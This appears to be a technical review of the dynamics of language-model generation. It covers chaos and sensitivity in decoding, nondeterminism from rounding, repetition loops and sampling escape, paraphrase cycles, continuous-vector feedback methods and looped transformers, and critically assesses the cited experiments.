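The researchers also followed a small change to one token through all 28 layers. The change grew rapidly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle and shrank in the last ones. In the middle layers, doubling the initial change almost exactly doubled the resulting change, as expected of any smooth function when the initial change is small enough. The results for the separate parts and the whole stack were similar in Phi-4-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from Microsoft.

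This proportionality did not hold for very small changes. The model ran at 16-bit precision, in which neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 0.00049 apart, and the measured change never fell below about that size. Jaca and colleagues say that a perturbation must exceed this floor, but most of their perturbations were slightly smaller. The comparison isn't exact, because the floor applies to numbers inside the network, while the perturbations were made to embeddings. Still, some pairs may have separated because the altered input led to different rounding errors. Repeating the experiment at 32-bit precision would show how much rounding affected the results.

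### Can a change outlast the attention window?

If attention carries the change forward, limiting attention should affect when the texts separate. Jaca and colleagues let each token attend only to the most recent w tokens, including itself, and used a perturbation of 0.0001. The texts never separated with w = 1, separated almost at once with very small windows, stayed together for the whole run with medium-sized windows, and separated after a delay with large windows.

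The researchers explain the stability of medium windows by saying that the altered prompt leaves the window before it can change a token. But in any sliding cache, the entries of later tokens still carry some of the prompt's influence. In a 28-layer model with a window of 50, the change could affect predictions up to 28 × 49 = 1,372 tokens after the prompt.

The two texts can therefore still separate after the prompt has left the window. They stay together only if the change has also become too weak to reverse a near-tie, or if the shared text has grown longer than this limit. After that many identical tokens, everything still in the window is the same in both versions, so they can never separate.

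Poor prediction could also explain the fast separation in very small windows, and it is a simpler explanation than strong coupling between neighbouring tokens. A model trained to use long contexts predicts poorly from only a few words, so its top candidates may be tied more often.

### Recurrence plots and dimension

A recurrence plot is a grid with a mark wherever the vectors at two positions in the text are unusually close. If the path of vectors retraces an earlier part of itself for five tokens, it leaves a diagonal line of five marks. Periodic motion produces long diagonals, random noise produces scattered marks, and the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, produces many short diagonals. Jaca and colleagues found mostly scattered marks in the first layer and short diagonals of various lengths in the last, which they interpret as a sign of chaos.

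Ordinary text could also produce such lines, because writers reuse phrases and sentence patterns. Lists with a fixed format produced especially regular plots. Farid measured the share of marks that lie on diagonals for ten GPT-2 texts at each of three temperatures. The median share was 0.67 at temperature 0.3, 0.32 at 0.9 and 0.17 at 1.6. Nine of the ten texts at temperature 0.3 ended in exact loops. The lines therefore largely reflect repetition. Plots of human-written answers to the same prompts would help, since the model's sensitivity can't have affected the choice of words.

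The correlation dimension measures how quickly the number of pairs of points within a given distance of each other grows as that distance increases. Doubling the distance doubles the number of pairs for points along a line and quadruples it for points on a surface. The first layer's vectors behaved like random vectors, but the last layer's appeared to have a much lower dimension. Sampling at temperature 0.6 disrupted this pattern.

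The researchers caution that the exact value depends on the distance measure. The length of the text also limits it. A text that fills the model's window of 3,096 tokens has about 4.8 million pairs. Counting them over a tenfold range of distances can't give an estimate above 6.7 (the base-10 logarithm of 4.8 million), even if the true dimension is in the hundreds. Repeated phrases create close pairs, so sampling might affect the estimate by reducing repetition.

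Both methods use one hidden vector per token, and Jaca and colleagues themselves conclude that such a vector is not the state. Distances between single vectors fluctuated so much that the researchers had to compare sliding windows of several tokens. They suggest that a language model is closer to a delay system, whose next value depends on a stretch of its past:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, xₜ₋₁, …, xₜ₋ₖ)

A wider window makes any noisy series look smoother, so the smoothing is weak evidence. But the conclusion agrees with the exact results, in which the state is the cache or the text. The recurrence plots and dimension estimates therefore describe a projection of the system, and a projection can look irregular even if the full system isn't chaotic.

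### Rounding errors as real perturbations

Changes this small also occur in everyday use. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. In three-digit arithmetic, 100 + 0.4 rounds back to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces most of the variation in greedy outputs to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which the chips add numbers. The server returns identical results for identical batches, but a user can't control what others send, so the same prompt can produce slightly different logits each time.

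The lab asked a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. They first differed at token 103, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the lab used software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

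This result shows the bottleneck in a much larger model, but with a different kind of perturbation. Jaca and colleagues changed the input once, whereas rounding can differ at every step, so rounding differences are closer to small, continual noise than to a change in initial conditions.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that greedy outputs also change with the number and version of the graphics processors, as well as with batch size. In reasoning models, rounding differences in early tokens can lead to different chains of thought and affect accuracy. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers built the lab's solution into SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. In one of the lab's speed tests, determinism raised the running time from 26 to 42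 seconds.

### Is this chaos?

Like chaotic paths, the paths of greedy decoding are bounded, irregular and sensitive to tiny changes. Boundedness is weak evidence of chaos, because normalisation keeps the final vectors within a fixed range in any transformer, trained or not. The 80 answers about Feynman show that the sensitivity is real.

Pakniyat proved that greedy decoding with a finite window must eventually repeat, which rules out chaos in the strict sense. This objection is rather formal, because every simulation on a digital computer has finitely many states, and researchers still call simulations of the Lorenz system chaotic when the repetition lies far beyond any practical run. The jumps are a more serious objection to calling decoding chaotic. In these experiments, small differences mostly stayed small until a near-tie between candidate words let them change which one was chosen,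 whereas in a chaotic system they would grow steadily until they were large.

Isolated tipping points can also make texts diverge after a small perturbation, without chaos. A millimetre may decide which of two oceans a raindrop reaches if it lands on a mountain ridge, but drops that land elsewhere flow downhill predictably. If decoding works this way, the gap between the top two logits at each step should show where texts are likely to separate. A dynamical account would have to predict this better than the gap does, and Jaca and colleagues do not make that comparison. Their evidence about paths across tokens also comes from a single small model. "Sensitive at near-ties" describes ordinary decoding more accurately than "chaotic". Chaos can arise when decoding is modified to feed back soft tokens, which removes the bottleneck of choosing a single token at each step.

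### Repetition loops

Farid generated 320 tokens by greedy decoding from each of 40 prompts, using GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. Both models ended in an exact loop on 37 prompts. The median loop was 23 tokens long in GPT-2 and 22 in Pythia.

The hidden vectors also approached a repeating path. Farid compared each final-layer vector with the one from the same point in the previous cycle. In GPT-2, the median distance fell from 51% of the vectors' length in the first cycle to 1.3% in the twelfth. The distance never reached zero, because the full state can't recur while the context grows. The loop is therefore an attractor only for the recent tokens and their vectors.

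Sampling gives the model a chance to leave. Farid compares this to a particle in a well, which random jolts occasionally knock over the edge. Temperature sets the strength of the jolts. The height of the barrier is the logit gap, Δ, between the token that continues the loop and a rival. The probability of staying in the loop at one step is

1 / (1 + Σ e^(−Δ/T))

where the sum includes every rival and T is the temperature. Multiplying these probabilities over all tokens in the loop gives the chance of completing another cycle.

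Suppose a loop has three tokens, each with one serious rival, and the gaps Δ are 2, 3 and 4. At T = 0.5, the three terms e^(−Δ/T) are 0.0183, 0.0025 and 0.0003. The probabilities of staying in the loop at each token are 0.9820, 0.9975 and 0.9997. Their product is 0.979, so the model has a 2.1% chance of leaving the loop in each cycle. The last column of the table uses only the smallest gap.

| Temperature | Chance of leaving per cycle | Average number of cycles until escape | e^(−2/T) |
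|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.034% | about 2,900 | 0.034% |
| 0.5 | 2.1% | 48 | 1.8% |
| 1 | 17.6% | 5.7 | 13.5% |

At low temperatures, the smallest gap almost completely determines the result. Chemists know this relation as the Arrhenius law, which describes how reaction rates depend on temperature. In GPT-2 and Pythia, Farid recovered the smallest gap from how the escape probability changed with temperature, with a median error of 6% to 7%.

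The law follows directly from the softmax formula, so the agreement is not a new finding about the models. Anyone with the next-token probabilities could calculate the same chance of escape without the analogy to particles in wells. But the formula doesn't determine how the gaps change as a loop continues.

### A barrier that deepens

The gaps grow as the loop repeats. In GPT-2, the median smallest gap rose from 0.36 in the second cycle to 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. For most loops in both models, a curve that levels off fitted this growth better than a straight line or a logarithm. The curve typically levelled off at 4.2 in GPT-2 and 3.6 in Pythia-160M.

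Farid proves that the model always escapes the loop eventually if the barrier levels off. If the barrier instead grows like γ ln c, where c is the number of cycles, the model may stay in the loop forever at any temperature below γ.

For a barrier that levels off at Δ∞, the chance of escape settles at about m e^(−Δ∞/T) per cycle, where m is the number of equally good exits. The model has an even chance of surviving N cycles when this equals (ln 2)/N. Solving for the temperature gives

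T = Δ∞ / ln(mN / ln 2)

The temperature needed to leave a loop within N cycles therefore falls very slowly, roughly as 1/ln N. For GPT-2, the median was 0.67 for one cycle and 0.40 for 1,024 cycles. From four cycles upwards, the formula fitted the medians to within 0.009 for GPT-2 and 0.019 for Pythia-160M. But its fitted constants don't match the actual gaps and numbers of exits. For Pythia, the fitted m is about 6.6 million, whereas a loop of 22 tokens with a vocabulary of about 50,000 has only about 1.1 million exits.

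The long-run values also rely on extrapolation. A loop of the median length, 23 tokens, can complete at most 13 full cycles in 320 tokens, and Farid assumed that later cycles would behave like the last one recorded. Chen and Wang tested far more cycles, with up to 200 copies of a sentence, on newer models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The model's preference for the next repeated token rose steeply at first and then, in most models, continued to rise slowly. They measured the median over positions rather than the smallest gap, so their result doesn't directly contradict the levelling-off, but it is a reason to doubt that the barrier stops growing.

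Larger models also had deeper wells. The temperature needed for a 50% chance of escape within 16 cycles was 0.43 in Pythia-70M and 0.64 in Pythia-1B.

Common sampling methods can make a repetition loop impossible to escape. Top-p sampling keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a total probability such as 0.9, so if the loop's next token has at least that probability, it is the only one left. Chen and Wang found that this ruled out escape in 71% to 100% of the repeated passages, depending on the model. Removing the cutoff made little difference within 3,000 tokens because the chance of escape was still very small. At temperature 0.6, Qwen3-4B looped until the length limit in 53 of 360 texts without the cutoff and 59 with the model's usual settings.

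A model can also repeat itself without entering an exact loop. Farid gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, 18 mathematics problems and a limit of 1,024 tokens. At temperature 0.2 it never looped exactly, but it kept rechecking the same step in slightly different words, and 13 of its 18 answers hit the limit. The escape law doesn't apply here because there is no single repeating sequence to leave.

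### Attempts to break the loop

Farid built three controllers for GPT-2 to try to turn the explanation into a remedy. The baseline, a fixed temperature of 0.8, produced coherent text 82% of the time. A text counted as coherent if it was no more repetitive, and no harder for another language model to predict, than most human writing.

The first controller raised the temperature whenever it detected a loop. At a base temperature of 0.3, it cut the share of looping texts from 68% to 6%, but 94% of the texts were still repetitive. The second deleted the loop, banned its first token at that point and tried again. At a base temperature of 0.5, it removed every exact loop, but 91% of the texts were still repetitive. The third continually adjusted the temperature according to recent repetition and surprise. Between 21% and 83% of its texts were coherent, and the top figure fell to 82% when the three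 prompts Farid had used to tune the controller were excluded. None of the three controllers beat the best fixed temperature.

Farid concludes that the context keeps the model in the loop, while the controllers change only the noise. This explanation fits the first controller, which leaves the repeated text in place, better than the second, which deletes it. A base temperature of 0.5 may simply be too low, since more than half of GPT-2's texts loop or repeat themselves at any fixed temperature below about 0.67.

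Chen and Wang had more success with a penalty that grows with each repetition. If the last 24 tokens have occurred before, their method counts how often each candidate followed them and lowers that candidate's logit. With their settings, the penalty is 0.8 after two earlier occurrences and triples with each further one, reaching 21.6 after five. It soon exceeds the logit advantage of the token that continues the loop, whereas a penalty with a fixed maximum may never do so.

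They added this rule to DRY, a popular repetition penalty whose matching stops at line breaks, colons and quotation marks, so it misses many loops in structured output. Of 1,800 texts from five models, the number that looped until the length limit fell from 150 to zero with the combined method. The new rule alone left one such text and preserved the models' accuracy on mathematics problems. When users asked for exact repetition, the combined method reduced the success rate from above 90% to about 10%.

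This remedy came from comparing how fast the penalty and the model's preference grow, which is a dynamical argument. But the method uses only the text and the logits, so it doesn't assume that hidden vectors move towards an attractor.

### Paraphrasing in circles

Loops can also form when a model repeatedly rewrites a whole text. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, asked models to paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. The state here is the current version of the text. The model receives only that version and a fixed prompt, which together determine the probabilities of the next version.

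The texts soon began to alternate between two similar forms. In one example from GPT-4o-mini, a Senate rule "serves as a safeguard" in round 7, "acts as a protection" in round 8 and "serves as a safeguard" again in round 9. Wang and colleagues scored this pattern as one minus the average edit distance between versions two rounds apart, so identical versions would score 1. For English sentences, the scores they list for six models ranged from 0.60 for Llama 3 70B to 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. A text that stopped changing would also score 1, so a high score alone isn't evidence of a two-step cycle. Comparisons of all 15 versions show the alternation, because even-numbered rounds resemble one another more than they resemble odd-numbered ones.

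The two-step cycle probably arises because a paraphrase must differ from its input but keep the meaning. If B is the model's most likely paraphrase of A, then A, or something close to it, is often a good paraphrase of B. If the model must also avoid the version before its input, it needs a third form, so the cycle should take three steps. Wang and colleagues found this three-step cycle when they also gave the model the previous paraphrase.

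They found similar alternation in other rewriting tasks, including translation back and forth between two languages. The translation result is weak support, because switching languages every round guarantees a two-step pattern.

The cycle persisted through random changes of prompt and alternation between four models. Replacing 5% of the text with synonyms after every round lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words lowered it to 0.62. Higher temperatures weakened the pattern without removing it, until the output became nonsense. This resistance to disturbance is better evidence for an attractor than repetition alone.

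However, the procedure suppressed randomness because the program kept only the most probable of the ten candidates the model produced in each round. When Wang and colleagues picked a candidate at random instead, the cycle became weaker, so their standard scores overstate how regular the alternation would be if a user accepted each paraphrase as it came.

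## Closed-loop experiments: feeding continuous vectors back into the model

In ordinary decoding, only the chosen token becomes the next input. Some newer methods feed back a vector instead. Their developers hope that a vector can represent several possible next steps at once, or carry reasoning that would take many words to write out. A small change in the vector also passes directly to the next step, so it can grow even when the leading tokens aren't close enough for it to alter which one is chosen.

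The vector can be a soft token, which is the average of all token embeddings weighted by their probabilities, or the model's final-layer hidden vector. Looped transformers instead send the output of a block of layers back through the same block before choosing a token. The state depends on the design:

| Design | State | Update rule |
|---|---|---|
| Soft tokens, growing context | KV cache and newest soft token | Fixed, but the state grows |
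| Soft token, fixed prompt, one-token window | The soft token alone | Fixed |
| Hidden-vector feedback | KV cache and newest hidden vector | Fixed, but the state grows |
| Looped layers | Looped vectors at all positions in the text | Fixed while the text stays the same |

### A map with a one-token memory

The most detailed study is by Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, and uses the design with a one-token window. Most of the work is on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with 24 layers and 896 numbers per vector. The model reads a fixed prompt of 37 tokens, which tells it that it is an AI talking with another AI, followed by a single vector x. It computes the probability p of each token at temperature T, and the next vector is

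F(x) = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + pₙeₙ

where e₁ to eₙ are the embeddings of all 151,936 tokens. The new vector replaces the old one at the same position, so the context never grows. The prompt's keys and values don't change either. The 896 numbers in x are therefore a complete state, and the same rule applies at every step. This lets Jones search for cycles of the model's own map, as Sussillo and Barak searched for fixed points in recurrent networks.

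The state can't grow without bound. A weighted average of two embeddings lies on the line between them, and an average of three lies inside their triangle. Similarly, averages of all the embeddings fill a bounded region, which every orbit enters after one step and never leaves. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees at least one fixed point, though it may be unstable.

Jones varies the temperature and the strength of steering, which adds a fixed vector to the residual stream at every position. The main steering vector is the average difference between the model's activations on eight philosophical sentences and eight neutral ones. Its meaning isn't essential to producing chaos, since in one scan of the 0.5-billion-parameter model, 6.8% of settings were chaotic with this vector and 7.6% to 12.5% with three random vectors of the same length.

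### Why small differences grow or shrink

The Jacobian of this map splits into factors:

DF = (1/T) Σ J

J is the Jacobian of the network from its input to its final hidden vector. Σ is the covariance matrix of the token embeddings, weighted by the model's next-token probabilities. It measures how widely the embeddings of likely tokens spread around their average. If the model has separate input and output embeddings, Σ is instead the covariance between the two sets.

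Suppose only two tokens compete, with embeddings e₁ and e₂ and probabilities p and 1 − p. Let d = e₁ − e₂. The first embedding differs from the average by (1 − p)d and the second by −pd, so

Σ = p(1 − p)² ddᵀ + (1 − p)p² ddᵀ = p(1 − p) ddᵀ

If d has length one, Σ multiplies a change along d by 0.25 when the two tokens are equally likely and by 0.0099 when one has a probability of 99%. When one has all the probability, the factor is zero, so a slight change in the logits no longer moves the average. Lowering the temperature concentrates the probability, which shrinks Σ, but it also increases 1/T. The table gives p(1 − p)/T for two tokens whose embeddings are one unit apart.

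| Temperature | Tied logits | Logits 1 apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.00045 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

At low temperatures the map therefore behaves like greedy decoding, except near ties. At high temperatures it shrinks every difference, and Jones proves that above some threshold all orbits converge to a single fixed point. The proof assumes the worst case at every step, so the threshold it gives for this model is above 2,700. In four long scans without steering, chaos appeared only between temperatures of about 0.6 and 1.9, so the theorem does little to help locate it.

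The formula also helps separate the network's contribution from the output layer's. If the network passed x through unchanged, and the input and output embeddings were the same, an energy function would decrease at every step, which would rule out cycles and chaos. The transformer is therefore necessary for chaos in this model. But the extra growth under steering came mainly from competition between tokens. Jones recomputed the growth of small differences along 14 chaotic orbits, taking one factor from the steered model and the other from the unsteered one. The steered output factor raised the growth rate by 0.81 per step, while the steered network factor lowered it by 0.49. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the output factor's effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

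### Cycles, chaos and repeated text

Jones labels a setting chaotic if nearby orbits separate at a rate above 0.001 per step and the orbit does not repeat with a period of 32 steps or fewer. In a scan of 262,144 settings, 30% met both criteria. These labels are based on 300 measured steps, and some orbits settle into a cycle later. Of 192 randomly chosen settings labeled chaotic, 143 had not settled after 100,000 steps.

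Other settings produced periodic text, such as "is it is it" or paragraph after paragraph of "The existence". Chaos with periodic windows appeared in all three model families tested, Qwen2.5, OLMo-2 and Llama 3. Temperature alone produced it in 11 of 14 standard models. With steering, 20.8% of tested settings were chaotic in Llama 3.3 70B, but Jones confirmed chaos in only 6 of 1,024 settings in Qwen2.5-72B, so the evidence at the largest size is limited. A mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters settled down, whereas smaller standard models of its family were chaotic.

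The text from this loop can repeat even when the state is chaotic, because the text records only the most probable token at each step. Along one line of 1,400 temperatures, the loop was chaotic at 182. At 65 of these, the most probable token followed an exact cycle for all 2,000 steps, while the token probabilities kept changing without repeating.

### Predicting the time near a vanished cycle

As steering increases, the "is it" cycle meets an unstable cycle and both disappear, an event called a fold. Just past the fold, orbits still slow down where the cycle used to be. Let v be the position along the slow direction and ε the distance in steering strength beyond the fold. Near the fold, one trip around the old two-step cycle changes v approximately according to

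v → v + 4.83ε + 25.4v²

Jones computed both coefficients from the network's derivatives, without fitting them to any orbits. With ε = 0.00001, v moves by about 0.00005 per trip at the centre of the channel and nine times as much at its edges, which are 0.0039 from the centre. The equation predicts 71 trips to cross the whole channel, and the network took 71. At ε = 0.0001, the predicted and measured counts were both 14 trips.

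For a stricter test, Jones located four new folds and predicted 48 passage times before running the orbits. One formula came within one trip of the measured time in 42 cases, counting all 24 in the first stage, where it was a secondary forecast, and 18 of 24 in the second, where it was the main forecast. Jones had required every main forecast to be within one trip, and neither stage met this criterion. The formula's six misses all occurred at the same fold, where the orbits crossed 3% to 5% faster than predicted.

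Even with these failures, the test is much stronger evidence than a good fit to recordings. The forecasts came first, and the passage times depend on how the network's response changes as its input moves, which the next-token probabilities at a single step don't show.

As steering changed, the period of a 3-step cycle also doubled to 6, 12, and so on up to 768 and beyond. In many simple maps, the distances between successive doublings shrink by a ratio that approaches Feigenbaum's constant, 4.6692. The last ratio Jones measured was 4.6688. The constant also appears in maps unrelated to language, so this result identifies the kind of chaos but doesn't explain what the model computes.

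Jones also proved the existence of three attracting cycles using interval arithmetic, which tracks guaranteed upper and lower bounds through every calculation. One has period 8. The other two, with periods 2 and 3, exist at the same temperature and steering strength, so the starting vector can determine which text the model repeats. The proofs use the full equations of the transformer, so John and colleagues' warning about inferring attractors from recordings doesn't apply. However, Jones proved convergence to the cycles of periods 2 and 3 only from extremely small neighbourhoods, and has no such proof for chaos.

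### Rounding errors in chaotic loops

Rounding errors change the loop's output far more often in the chaotic regime than in the periodic one. Jones ran each of 192 chaotic and 192 periodic settings of the small model twice at 64-bit precision, changing only how the software grouped them into batches. Late in the run, the most probable tokens differed between the two versions in 173 of the chaotic loops and 7 of the periodic ones. In the chaotic loops, the vectors separated at about the time expected from their Lyapunov exponents. The experiments on ordinary greedy decoding did not show this steady growth in separation.

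The contrast disappeared at bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, where almost all loops, periodic or not, separated within one or two steps. Users therefore can't rely on the exponent to predict whether two ordinary low-precision runs will match exactly.

The effect on answers is also less clear than the effect on the loop. Jones tested Soft Thinking, a published method that feeds back soft tokens while the context grows. In Qwen2.5-7B, changing the batch size altered 21% of the method's answers to grade-school math problems, compared with 2.3% for ordinary step-by-step greedy decoding. But when the same procedure fed back only the most probable token, changing the batch size still altered 17.6% of answers, which is not reliably different from 21%. The procedure answered at most 30% of the problems correctly, compared with 89% for greedy decoding, so its answers may just have been easy to change.

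Results were similar for three stronger reasoning models. Nearly all the changed answers were on problems where the model reached a length limit. When it finished within the limits under both batch sizes, only 3 of 480 Soft Thinking answers changed. Chaos in the one-token loop did not predict errors in ordinary sampled answers either. On multiplication problems, accuracy was 7.1 points lower for prompts with chaotic loops, but the gap vanished after Jones accounted for difficulty.

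Jones states that ordinary generation with a growing context is a different system, so chaos in this map is not evidence of chaos in a chatbot. A one-token window is also unusually short. With a window of its last 8 or 16 soft tokens, Qwen2.5-7B was chaotic at more than four-fifths of the tested temperatures, compared with a third for the one-token window. Those longer windows still have a fixed length, so the result can't be extended to a cache that keeps growing.

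### Soft tokens in a growing context

Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, studies whether a soft token can keep two lines of reasoning open as the context grows. Let w be the weight on token A, with the rest on token B, and let u = 2w − 1. An equal mixture has u = 0, and pure A has u = 1. If the network blends the two tokens' logits perfectly, the next mixture is

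u → tanh((b + Lu)/2)

L measures how much the ranking of possible next tokens differs between the two tokens, and b measures a preference common to both rankings. L and b change as the text grows, so the rule for u changes too, even though the transformer's weights stay fixed.

If b is zero and L stays at 4, a mixture with 55% on A moves to 60%, 69%, 82%, 93% and 97% on successive steps. With L = 1, a mixture with 75% on A moves to 62%, 56% and 53%. The balanced mixture changes from stable to unstable as L rises past 2. The information in the proportions is lost on both sides of this value, because the majority comes to dominate above it and different mixtures become indistinguishable below it.

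In Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma 4 E4B, L was mostly above 2 over 50 steps, and mixtures quickly moved towards one side. Backour ran each token separately and mixed only the logits, to isolate the effect of softmax from distortion inside the network. The measurements therefore don't describe complete soft-token decoding. Backour then divided the measured values of L by different temperatures and found that the behaviour changed near 2. But this test put the values back into the same equation, so it checks the mathematics more than the model.

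The network also distorts mixtures. Backour built vectors with half the weight on a word such as "blood" and a quarter each on words such as "grass" and "sky", then asked for their colour. Red received 99.5% of the probability on average, whereas a faithful blend would have given it half. On a scale where 1 means a two-token mixture is perfectly preserved and 0 means the output switches sharply from one token to the other at 50%, Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.13. Untrained copies averaged 0.61, so training made the switch much sharper.

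In practice, a soft token may act almost like a single token, which partly restores the bottleneck it was meant to remove. If L and b stay constant, Backour's equation can't produce the chaos that Jones found, because tanh always rises or always falls as u increases. A map of one number with that property can only settle on one value or alternate between two.

### Feeding back hidden vectors

The Coconut method feeds the final-layer hidden vector back as the next input embedding. This bypasses the vocabulary, so the vector doesn't have to match any token's embedding. Each update, called a latent step, still adds keys and values to the cache.

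In *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a version called Switch on Qwen3-8B. The model writes ordinary text until it produces a special token that starts a block of latent steps, and another token returns it to text. They trained it by first marking uncertain passages in written solutions, then gradually replacing those passages with latent steps, and finally rewarding correct answers through reinforcement learning.

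Switch solved 79.3% of the problems in MATH-500, compared with 46.6% to 53.6% for three earlier methods that feed back hidden vectors. Those methods produced about ten visible tokens per problem, while Switch produced 1,721, so much of the difference may come from visible reasoning. A model trained only to reason in text scored 80.6% with 2,079 tokens, so Switch came close to its accuracy with 17% fewer visible tokens.

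To test whether the latent steps affected answers, Yang and colleagues replaced or removed them on problems where the model had used them and answered correctly.

| Change to the latent steps | Still correct |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Replace each vector with a random one of the same length | 90.5% |
| Omit the latent steps | 81.0% |
| Replace each vector with zeros | 33.3% |

They conclude that the latent steps perform important, problem-specific computation. The zero-vector result shows that the input to these steps can affect the answer, but the trained model has probably never received a zero vector, so it may disrupt processing in general. The random vector is a better control. It removes the problem-specific information, and the model still answered correctly about nine times out of ten, so most of these answers did not depend on what the hidden vectors contained.

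The sample may also be very small. The percentages match 19, 17 and 7 correct answers out of 21, in which case random vectors and omitted steps differ by only two problems. Because the test included only problems the model had already solved, no change could raise the score.

There is also little recurrence to analyse. At every latent step, the model assigned a probability close to 1 to the end-of-block token, and it continued only because the program required at least four steps. Yang and colleagues locate the useful computation in a single transition at the start of the block. One transition can influence an answer, but it isn't enough to show an attractor or measure a long-run exponent.

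### Repeating the same layers

A looped transformer, unlike a standard one, applies the same block of layers on every pass, often adding the original input again each time. For a given text, the block's update rule is autonomous, and its fixed points are real fixed points of the model. The model still outputs an ordinary token after looping, so the bottleneck between successive tokens remains.

Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, write the update as

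h → Ah + Be + R(h, e)

where h is the looped vector, e comes from the input text and R contains the nonlinear part of the block. If h is a single number, R is zero and Be is 1, then A = 0.5 leads to the fixed point 2. With A = 1, h grows by 1 on every pass and never settles. For a matrix, the corresponding measure is the spectral radius, the size of its largest eigenvalue. Training runs that broke down had learned a spectral radius of at least 1, while successful runs stayed below it.

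Parcae, a design that forces the spectral radius of A below 1, trained successfully at all five learning rates tested, while the unconstrained model did so only at the lowest. The dynamical description was useful in practice because diagnosing the problem this way led directly to the fix.

The condition on A doesn't guarantee that the full model settles, because R can add instability. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* reports that a minority of random initialisations stayed bounded without reaching a fixed point. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) describes loops that oscillate around a fixed point, and proves that damping can stop the oscillation without moving the point. For instance, x → −1.2x + 4.4 has a fixed point at 2, but from any other starting value x swings around 2 by a growing amount. Damping the loop by moving only halfway to the new value at each step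 gives x → −0.1x + 2.2, which settles at 2.

Convergence creates another problem if the input enters only at the start. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) shows that in a stable loop near a fixed point, the influence of the starting vector decays exponentially, so the loop can lose the information needed to answer. Adding the input on every pass avoids this by making the fixed point depend on the text.

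Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four trained models for 128 passes. Three settled quickly: a Parcae model, a version of Llama converted to loops, and Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters. All three receive the input again on each pass. Ouro, which doesn't, kept drifting.

After a loop settles, the state still changes from layer to layer within each pass. Suppose a block has two layers, x → 0.5x + 1 and x → 0.5x + 3. When the block is repeated, x settles into a cycle, with a value of 4.67 before the first layer and 3.33 after it. Blayney and colleagues found the same behavior in the trained models, where each layer's output approached its own fixed point and its attention pattern became constant.

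In Huginn, only about 0.02% of tokens from mathematics problems showed other behaviour, such as orbits. A long prompt describing the model's personality raised this to 0.14%. The exact shares depend on thresholds the researchers chose by eye. In a brief test of Huginn, Jones found convergence and an oscillating instability but no chaos.

To test whether stability matters, Blayney and colleagues trained 140-million-parameter models with different spectral radii of A, using up to 16 passes. With a radius of 0.25, prediction error stayed constant when the models ran for longer, but with a radius of 1 the vectors kept growing and the error rose. Stability therefore keeps extra passes from raising the error, but it also limits what they can add, because a vector that has stopped changing can't improve the answer. Tomihari and Karakida (2025) studied a different family of looped attention models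 in *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* and found that the best performers had a largest Lyapunov exponent close to zero, at the boundary between settling and instability.

Models that perform equally well can have different dynamics. In *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers*, Kim (2026) trained tiny looped networks, most with 16 numbers per vector, to decide whether a signal was positive or negative and remember the decision. All 15 networks in the main experiment reached 100% accuracy. Among ten networks that differed only in their initial weights, five changed their decision through a fold and one through a growing oscillation. One kept both decisions stable at every signal strength tested, and three had only one stable state.

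In the networks with a fold, the number of passes needed grows as the signal approaches the critical strength, and a signal four times closer needs twice as many passes. Kim predicted these numbers from the network's derivatives, and in seven networks the predictions were within a few percent of the measurements. If signals of all strengths near the fold are equally common, doubling the number of passes should cut the share of unfinished problems to a quarter, and the measured shares were close to this. The network with a growing oscillation did not follow this scaling law.

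Accuracy would not have distinguished these networks or predicted how much computation a hard case needs. Kim's networks are not language models, but researchers could run a direct test on large looped models by recording how many passes each problem takes to settle.
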